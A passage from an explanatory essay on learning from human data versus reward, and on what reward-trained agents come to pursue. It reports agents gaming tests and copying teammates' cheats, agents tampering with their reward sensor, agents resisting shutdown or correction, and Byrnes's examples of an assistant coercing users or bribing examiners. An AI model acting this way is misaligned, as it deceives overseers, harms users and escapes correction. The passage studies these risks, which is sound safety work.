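Still, the argument from culture supports learning from people more than training by imitation. Copying spreads a discovery, but someone first has to make it by trial and error. People also don't copy the way a language model does in pretraining. Karpathy suggests that the closest equivalent to human copying is to show a model a problem with a person's worked example, and reward it for solving the problem. The human data is then part of the environment, and reward drives the learning, which the reward-is-enough hypothesis allows. An agent trained without any human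 data would lack the whole cultural inheritance, including whatever human-like motives a model picks up from text.

Sutton answers that although every child has to learn about the world again, engineers could copy what one digital agent has learned into the next. He expects this copying to be much more important than learning from people. Agents could then build up a culture of their own. They might do so quickly in mathematics, where a computer can check a result in seconds, but they would have no such quick check when learning to hunt seals.

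### Whether copying people limits a system

Go provides the cleanest test. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained two networks with the same architecture. One learned to predict the moves in human expert games, and the other, AlphaGo Zero, learned by self-play, starting from random weights. The network trained on human games was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger.

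Imitation alone doesn't train a network to play a move that no expert would play, however good the move is. The network can still become better than most of its teachers. Suppose six players in ten find the right move in some position and the other four split among several bad ones. A network that always plays the most popular move plays the right move there every time. This helps only where the most popular move is correct, so the teachers' play still limits how good the network can become.

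The experiment compared imitation alone with self-play alone, so it can't show that starting from human games does harm. The original AlphaGo learned from human games and then from self-play, and it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo Zero later beat that version 100–0. Sutton credits such improvements to giving up human knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a different training method, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. Human data was clearly unnecessary in Go, but there is much less evidence that starting with it limited how strong a program could become through self-play.

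### Starting from human data and going further

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an experiment that removed one kind of human data from a language model's training. The model, R1-Zero, started from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, because the team suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what it would try. It got one reward for a correct final answer, which a program checked, and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

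During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek went back to training on thousands of examples of reasoning before applying reward, to make the answers easier to read.

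R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can do without worked solutions after pretraining, but not that it can do without human data, because the pretrained model already solved about one competition problem in six. In training, R1-Zero attempted each problem 16 times. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds in 93% of cases, so training nearly always has a correct attempt to reinforce. The human text it had learned from presumably also included many examples of people checking their work.

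AlphaProof went further beyond its human examples. Silver and Sutton say that it began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that it solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal level.

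People wrote 0.1% of the proofs AlphaProof learned from, and it found the rest itself. But its network had first learned to predict code and mathematical text, and most of its practice problems were translations of problems that people had written. People had also invented the formal language and the definitions it used.

### How pass@k works

R1-Zero may have learned new ways of reasoning, or it may have learned to make more reliable use of those it already had. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem:

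pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Pass@k before RL | Pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 5 | 41% | 60% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 50 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful for getting a single answer, but the pretrained model overtakes it at nine attempts and solves almost everything by fifty. Researchers call it sharpening when training raises pass@1 but not pass@k for large k. If training had added abilities, the trained model should stay ahead even when both models get many attempts.

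### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found sharpening in mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but their base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems at k = 128, the share solved by a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points higher than the share solved by its trained version. In one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

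Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since the answer to a mathematics problem is often a single number, so the team read the models' reasoning. For 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, it had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, raised pass@k at every k. This counts against the view that imitation sets a ceiling on ability, because in these experiments imitation, but apparently not reward, added abilities. However, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

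Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that it does, and that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. More recent evidence is mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In another of the paper's experiments, 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%. The paper counts this as a modest gain in reasoning, although higher accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model gained a new ability or sharpened an existing one.

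Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary language model has read, so it is hard to say what was new to it. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small network on an artificial language. The language's rules allowed replacements such as "ae" by "c" and "bc" by "a", and the pretraining data contained only single replacements, one after another. The network then got a reward for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. Within that limit, it could not solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

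With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained network solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. These shortcuts appeared reliably only if the pretraining data had contained enough examples of several simplifications in a row, so reinforcement learning built on what the network had begun to learn in pretraining.

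The team then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. Before this training, the model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts.

The token limit seems to explain much of this difference. The starting model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit, so it might have solved many of the longer ones with room to write out every step. The model gained a way to shorten its solutions. This is a real skill, and it carried over to a kind of shortcut that training had never required, but the gain may be smaller than it looks from the numbers.

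Agents that use tools have produced conflicting results. *KARL* (2026) reports that after training, a search agent's best result from two attempts beat its base model's best from 16. But 16 attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 128 attempts and found that base models overtook their trained versions in most tests. In a simulated online shop, the base version of Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters failed every attempt on 12.4% of the tasks, compared with 44.0% for the trained version. The researchers had turned off the trained models' thinking mode, and the companies that built these models haven't fully disclosed how they trained them, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the difference.

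Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained networks on human chess games and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, the reward mostly made correct moves that a network already preferred more likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the network's top three choices, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. More pretraining led to better results and faster improvement under reinforcement learning. As total computation grew, though, the best share to use for reinforcement learning also grew, from 5% to 32% for one small network.

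Imitating worked solutions first may reduce what a model can discover. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a model partway through pretraining. If the model first trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more consistent at producing solutions it could already reach. The paper attributes this to the model refining the solutions it has seen instead of looking for others. This fits DeepSeek's suspicion about human reasoning and is some of the better evidence that this particular kind of imitation narrows later learning.

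In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the dispute has no single answer because the effect of reward depends on what the pretrained model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reward makes them more frequent. If it can do every part of a task but hardly ever puts the parts together, it may learn the combination or may never earn a reward. If it lacks some of the parts, someone probably has to teach them first. In Qu's experiments, small models that could reliably do every part still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the parts was enough to start the learning.

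Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, so its chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) is about 1%. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time. This would look like a new ability on a pass@1024 test, even though training only made each step more reliable.

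The distinction between adding and sharpening is therefore a matter of degree. AlphaZero's random starting network gave some probability to every legal move, so strictly speaking self-play only sharpened it, but AlphaZero still learned new things about Go. Yue and colleagues recognize that even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts, so they test realistic numbers of attempts. By that standard, short training on a well-prepared language model seems mostly to sharpen it, while some longer or better-designed training produces new combinations of existing skills.

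### The 2025 forecasts in late 2026

Silver and Sutton argued in 2025 that human data can't contain theorems nobody has thought of. Systems built on pretrained language models have since proved several. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November mathematicians gained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI. In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

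These results show that a system that starts by imitating people can discover things no person knew. Imitation alone may still have a ceiling.

The results also can't show that reward without human data would have been enough, because the models had learned from human mathematics before they proved anything. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the outside experts who accepted OpenAI's proof, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the proof hadn't properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. An agent without human data would first have had to develop quantum field theory. A fair test would give a second system the same computing power and no human text, as the AlphaGo Zero experiment did on a small scale for Go. Nobody has published such a test for research mathematics, so the results can't show that human data is necessary either.

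Sutton set mathematics apart in 2025. His main complaint was that a language model isn't surprised by what happens and doesn't change because of it. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing this because it puts a system in unfamiliar environments that the system can learn only by acting in them. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all the environments and leading models scored below 1%.

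By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and on the standard setup Astra scored 70.3%. Either score is far too high for a system that ignores what its actions do. Sutton could reply that the network's weights stay fixed, so the model has to relearn each environment the next time. That is a real limitation, but a narrower complaint than the one he made to Patel.

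Sutton also expected systems that learn from experience to supersede those that depend on human knowledge. This hadn't happened by December 2026, when the strongest public models still began with pretraining. However, he hadn't given a date, and Oak Lab was only a few months old.

The forecast that agents will learn "predominantly" from experience is harder to check, because AI companies don't publish enough about how they train their best models. Anthropic describes the data for Claude Fable 5 only in broad categories. Outsiders don't know how many worked proofs the record-setting models imitated after pretraining, which problems and environments the models practised on, or whether any of these resembled ARC-AGI-3. Outsiders also don't know how much of the computing power went into reinforcement learning. If most of it did, the forecast may already have come true, but in systems that began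 by predicting human text.

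## What an agent trained by reward comes to pursue

AI companies disagree about how much their agents should learn from people, but nearly all of them train agents with rewards, which makes the agents better at getting those rewards. The 2021 paper hardly discusses the separate question of what an agent will pursue once it is intelligent and working somewhere new. Its claims nevertheless supply two premises of a well-known argument that advanced AI could be dangerous, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had developed years earlier.

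### Two premises from the pebble collector

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent can combine nearly any level of intelligence with nearly any goal. Silver and colleagues use the same word when they suggest that whether an agent becomes intelligent is often "orthogonal" to its goal. They saw this as an advantage for designers, who wouldn't need to find one special reward. But if rewards for collecting pebbles, cleaning and getting food all lead to much the same abilities, then becoming intelligent doesn't give an agent good goals or a reason to care about people.

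The other premise is that influence helps with almost any goal. To collect more pebbles, the agent in the 2021 paper may persuade people to help, invent technology and found a corporation. An agent rewarded for collecting stamps would have reason to do the same.

This premise applies more strongly the further ahead the agent looks. Suppose the pebble collector picks up 100 pebbles a day, and each day there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off for good. With a discount factor of 0.999 per day, its future is worth about 9,100 pebbles with that risk and 100,000 without it, so it would gain a lot by making sure nobody could switch it off. With a discount factor of 0.9, the figures are about 917 and 1,000, so it would gain little.

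For the agent to be dangerous, three more conditions must hold. It must be powerful enough that taking what it needs works better than trading for it, since a corporation that buys pebbles at a fair price does little harm. People must fail to notice this, or fail to stop it in time. And the agent must pursue something that conflicts with what people want, in new situations as well as in training. The hypothesis doesn't establish this last condition, because it is about the reward an agent receives, and an agent rewarded for pebbles may or may not end up pursuing pebbles.

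### Three things an agent might pursue

Suppose the designers put a sensor over a bin, and the agent's reward is the number of pebbles the sensor counts. During training the bin always stands at the foot of the same cliff. At least three different goals would then produce the same behaviour:

| What the agent pursues | In training | After something changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pebbles in the bin, as the designers intended | Fills the bin | Finds the bin if someone moves it |
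| A higher count, which is the reward signal itself | Fills the bin | Tampers with the sensor if it gets the chance |
| Pebbles at the foot of the cliff, which went with reward | Fills the bin | Leaves pebbles by the cliff even if the bin is elsewhere |

All three agents get the same reward in training, so the reward alone can't determine which one training produces. Which goal develops depends on what the network learns most easily. An agent may also have no goal in any useful sense, only habits that earned reward in training.

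The table assumes that the designers rewarded the right thing. Often they don't.

### Reward hacking

In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to drive in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Its designers wanted it to race, but they had rewarded it for points, and it scored well by circling. Getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't want is called reward hacking.

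Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a simplified reward, or proxy, is safe to optimize. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true one. In symbols, there are two policies π and π′ such that:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic, this proxy reward is hackable, because the robot prefers a clean attic (true value 1) to a clean bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe. The robot still gets no reward for the kitchen, but it never prefers a choice that is worse for the owner, because the kitchen is worth no more than the difference in reward between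 any two choices it ranks differently.

Small changes in what the owner values can make a safe proxy unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a reward of 1 for each room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same reward is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the other two rooms than by cleaning only the kitchen, even though those two rooms are worth only 2.5 together.

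Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can choose at random. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. A robot that cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. A robot that cleans the attic on 40% of days and the kitchen every day has a lower proxy reward, 0.4, but a higher true value, 1.4. Randomizing can make the difference in proxy reward as small as we like, so anything the designer left out of the proxy can outweigh it.

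Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The same is true if the agent is limited to policies that score well on the proxy. If the agent has a finite set of policies to choose from, some simplified rewards are safe, but designers can't easily tell which.

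This worst-case result shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true return, but not that training will make that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a less demanding standard for proxies. It counts optimizing a proxy as reward hacking only when the agent ends up with less true reward than an ordinary starting policy, such as typical human driving, would earn. Under that definition, a cleaning robot that neglects the kitchen might not be reward hacking. In practice, hacking is common but not universal. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some studies, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then suddenly collapsed, so early success can be misleading.

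The grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton recommend, such as profit and exam results, are proxies too, so they don't avoid this problem.

### Goal misgeneralization

Even a correct reward can produce an agent with the wrong goal. CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave agents a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the team put it in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

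An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have got the coin slightly more often just because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from ordinary incompetence, in which an agent in a new situation does nothing sensible. Their agents kept their skills but used them to pursue a different goal. "Move right" had worked perfectly in training and was probably easier to learn than "find the coin". Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the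 last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was.

In a more troubling case, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The agent came to pursue keys as an end in themselves, and in tests with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

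Silver and colleagues could reply that a long and varied life would break most such coincidences, as the randomly placed coins did. This is probably true of "move right", but it is less clear for keys and their real-world equivalents. Money, information and influence help an agent get reward almost everywhere, so a more varied environment might strengthen an agent's attachment to them.

### Whether agents pursue reward itself

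The CoinRun agents didn't pursue their reward signal, but researchers disagree about whether more advanced agents would. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that advanced agents would, under certain assumptions. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera reads.

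The agent could find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would follow the paper. From then on, the best way to get reward would be to control what the camera sees and to prevent anybody from interfering. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this conclusion:

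1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little compared with the rewards at stake.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some plan would secure control of its reward.
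6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

An agent can expect to gain from running a test only if its horizon is long enough. Suppose the agent receives 0.6 reward per step, gives the camera hypothesis a 1% chance, and would lose 1 unit of reward by running the test. If the hypothesis is right, the agent could receive 1 per step afterwards, a gain of 0.4. The test therefore raises expected total reward only if the agent's horizon includes more than 250 later steps, since 0.01 × 0.4 × 250 = 1.

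An agent that cares about only the next few rewards has little reason to experiment. Cohen also exempts chess programs, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet with a computer on it that keeps score. An agent that has to understand computers and cameras for its work is not exempt. Once it controlled its reward, it could always make that control slightly more secure, for example by building defences against comets. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the team concludes that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

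Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the assumption that training with reward makes an agent care about reward. Turner's argument starts from how training works. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the update after an action is:

θ ← θ + αG∇log π(A|S)

θ stands for the network's parameters, α is a small step size, G is the return, and the last term is the direction that makes action A more probable in state S. The return affects only the size and sign of the change. The network may never receive it as an input and doesn't need any concept of it.

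Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, which is probably something about recognizing and grasping rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it. A robot that cares about tidiness has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of tidying. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

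Training selects agents for getting reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that correlates with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet most people care more about food, love and other things that correlated with having descendants. Cohen answers that evolution is a slow and clumsy optimizer. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a learning algorithm with a world model can train an agent on simulated situations.

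Cohen's other reply is stronger. An agent that has to succeed in a series of unfamiliar video games can't have learned each game's goal in advance. It has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. If an agent gets far more reward than any person could, Cohen asks, "is that really going to happen without trying?" The XLand agents showed a crude version of this behaviour when they moved objects around until something produced a reward and then stopped. Turner accepts that broad training might reinforce thinking about reward, but expects it to be a secondary motive.

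The two arguments mostly apply to different agents:

| Agent | How reward affects its choices | What it probably pursues |
|---|---|---|
| A model-free policy, as in CoinRun | Through past training only | Something that went with reward |
| A policy that has to discover the goal of each new task | Also as evidence about the current task | Perhaps the reward signal |
| A planner in a closed game, such as MuZero | It compares plans by predicted reward | Winning the game |
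| A farsighted planner that learns in the open world | It compares plans by predicted reward | The reward signal, if Cohen's assumptions hold |

Turner's essay is mainly about model-free policy gradients. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real systems will come to resemble AIXI. That doubt seems reasonable for most agents built so far. The agents that Silver and Sutton want to build are closer to the last row, because they would plan with world models, keep learning and aim for rewards over months or years. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) find in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that whether an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward depends on the agent's design, so even a planner needn't have one.

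Continual learning also makes goal misgeneralization less stable. *Two notions of a goal* points out that after training ends, an agent only acts on what it has learned, whereas a continual learner keeps acquiring new aims from feedback. A CoinRun agent that kept learning would find that running right no longer earned reward and would start looking for the coin. But it would correct its goal only after making a mistake, and some mistakes can't be undone. The agent would also keep receiving a reward signal, which is the situation that worries Cohen.

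Turner's account also leaves agents with a reason to seek influence. A footnote quotes Quintin Pope's remark that the tidying robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. A robot might therefore resist its operators to protect its goal of clearing up rubbish, even if it doesn't care about reward.

### Cheating by current models

Today's language models don't fit neatly into any row of the table, because they learned from human text before they received any reward. Turner says the essay doesn't analyse that case. Experiments on these models have mostly concerned reward hacking in programming, where a model can pass an automatic test without solving the problem.

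Such cheating matters more if it changes how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites that paper among several studies suggesting that reward hacking learned in training can spread to unrelated tasks. If so, the training reinforced something broader than a way to pass one kind of test.

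Vaid's own experiments left the models' weights unchanged and varied only what the agents saw. The 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was faulty, so a correct program would always fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

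Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Once an agent had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, it cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

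One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the 70% fell to 39%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

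Vaid suggests that agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or may simply learn from it a method they wouldn't have found. Both seem to matter, since the label changed how often agents copied the same code, but many copied it even when the label said "rejected". Neither explanation requires an agent that pursues reward for its own sake. The agents received no reward during the experiments, and their behaviour changed with one line of text. These models may instead have competing tendencies to pass tests and to follow instructions, with the context affecting which is stronger.

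Cheating has also spread without a researcher planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind study in which agents working on mathematical proofs found a flaw in the automatic checker, and false proofs spread through a shared library. According to tbreak, about a quarter of the agents audited the false proofs, warned others or complained, but they had no means of stopping the cheating. It is hard to tell how much such agents influence one another. In another case, agents shared exploits on a message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that they would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

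### Agents without pretraining

Ineffable Intelligence's superlearner would have no human text to learn from, so only some of this evidence applies to it. The theorem on hackable proxies applies because it concerns rewards and policies and makes no assumption about how the agent learned. The evidence on goal misgeneralization also applies, since the CoinRun agents had no pretraining. The hide-and-seek agents weren't trained on text either, and they still exploited a flaw in their simulator to ride on boxes. Cohen's argument is about planning, so it would apply to any agent that met the six assumptions.

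The results on language models are harder to transfer to agents trained from scratch. Vaid's agents could read a rule, and they may have learned from human text that a rule matters less when others break it and get away with it. An agent without that background might not treat a label as permission. It could still copy a teammate's cheat because copying had earned reward before, which is how Silver and colleagues expect imitation to arise. Similarly, if learning to cheat on tests makes a language model behave badly elsewhere, this may be because human writing links one kind of dishonesty with others, and an agent trained from scratch would have no such link to learn.

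But the same background presumably helped Claude Opus 5.5 understand the instruction not to cheat and report the faulty test. Until a superlearner had learned a language, its designers couldn't give it such an instruction, and it could learn what they wanted only from the reward and the environment.

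## Whether a reward-driven agent could be kept aligned as it learns

Designers rarely get a reward right the first time, so one response to reward hacking is to let people keep correcting the reward while the agent learns. Silver and Sutton propose this in their 2025 paper, mainly to show that an agent driven by grounded rewards could still serve any goal a user has. They offer it as a sketch and say other approaches may also work.

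### A reward that users can correct

In their scheme, a neural network computes the agent's reward. A fitness assistant would use it like this:

1. The user gives the assistant a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. The network takes in the goal along with measured signals, such as the user's heart rate, sleep and steps, and puts out a single number.
3. The assistant learns which recommendations raise that number.
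4. The user reports how satisfied they are.
5. Training adjusts the network in response, and the assistant carries on with the corrected reward.

Suppose the network starts by giving one point for every beat per minute that the user's resting heart rate falls, every extra hour of sleep a night and every extra thousand steps a day. The assistant can recommend a hard programme or a moderate one:

| Programme | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward at first | User's rating | Corrected reward |
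|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 lower | 1 hour less | 8,000 more | 9 | 3 out of 10 | 1 |
| Moderate | 2 lower | Half an hour more | 3,000 more | 5.5 | 8 out of 10 | 6 |

The assistant recommends the hard programme, and the exhausted user complains. Training then raises the weight on sleep to 5 and halves the weight on steps. The moderate programme now scores higher, so the assistant switches to it.

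Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimization, because one optimization runs inside another. In symbols, it might look like this:

Inner: π_φ = the policy that maximizes the expected sum of r_φ(goal, signals)

Outer: φ = the settings that maximize the expected sum of F when the agent follows π_φ

Here r_φ is the reward network, φ stands for its adjustable settings, and F is the user's feedback. The inner optimization has far more data than the outer one. A tracker that takes a reading every minute produces 10,080 a week, while the user might rate the week once. Silver and Sutton see this as an advantage, since a little human data can guide a lot of learning. It also means the assistant may spend a week getting better at the wrong thing before anyone objects.

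According to a footnote in the paper, the user's feedback can also be described as the agent's one real reward, with the network's output as an intermediate reward that helps the agent earn it. The agent can have different reasons to accept or resist a correction under the two descriptions, even though they sound equivalent.

### The benefits and risks that Silver and Sutton see

An agent that keeps learning can cope with changes that a fixed system could not, such as a broken part, a pandemic or a scientific discovery. Silver and Sutton add that it could notice when it is worrying or upsetting people and change its behaviour. But how the agent responds to people's distress depends on its reward. An assistant rewarded for exhausting its user might learn to prevent the complaints instead of the exhaustion. An agent that learns to work around faulty hardware might also learn to work around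 an off switch.

Silver and Sutton's most important safety claim is that people can correct a bad reward gradually. They use Bostrom's example of an agent that turns all of Earth's resources into paperclips. If the reward were adaptable, they argue, signs of human concern would change what the agent was maximizing before it used up those resources. People already do something similar when they set goals for one another and revise them after someone exploits a loophole. Silver and Sutton concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, for people or for machines.

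They also expect the slow pace of the real world to limit how quickly AI can improve itself. Even if an AI designs a drug overnight, the trials take much longer. This is reasonable for medicine but hardly applies to mathematics or software, where AlphaProof could generate a hundred million proofs. A good world model also reduces the number of real experiments an agent needs, and training in simulation, which Ineffable Intelligence seems to favour, avoids much of the delay.

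According to the paper, learning from experience will increase some risks. People may lose jobs or misuse the agents. An agent that acts on its own for months gives people fewer opportunities to step in, and one that has moved away from human data and ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

### Whether an agent could game any measured signal

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents, agrees that the most powerful future AIs will probably be such agents. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that Silver and Sutton's scheme would produce an agent that cooperates with people only while it benefits from cooperating.

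He starts with the reward signals. The fitness assistant could earn more reward by forcing its user to exercise under threat of death, drugging the user to increase sleep, or attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. An assistant rewarded for a Spanish exam five years away could copy itself, steal money in case it proved useful, and bribe the examiner.

Byrnes thinks letting the user correct the reward doesn't solve this, because the agent could also force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. He takes the scheme to mean that feedback would set the weights on perhaps a hundred signals, and he calls the range of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If a capable agent would do something terrible under every possible set of weights, choosing them better wouldn't help.

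Byrnes supports the word "every" with a challenge rather than a proof. He offers to explain how to game any reward function that someone writes down. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues on hackable proxies gives him some support, because it shows that almost any simplified reward can rise while the true one falls. It doesn't show that a particular agent can find or carry out the harmful policy. For example, a fitness app that can only send messages can't use the paint shaker itself, though it might persuade somebody to use it.

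One reader objected in the comments that an agent can't force people to give good feedback while it is still forming its values, so it wouldn't learn to want to. Byrnes replied that when AlphaZero learns chess, it learns that losing its queen is bad but also discovers positions where it should sacrifice the queen. He argued that an agent capable of running a company would likewise keep finding strategies that were unavailable earlier. This seems right for agents that explore and plan well, which are the kind Silver and Sutton want.

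### Whether the agent would resist correction

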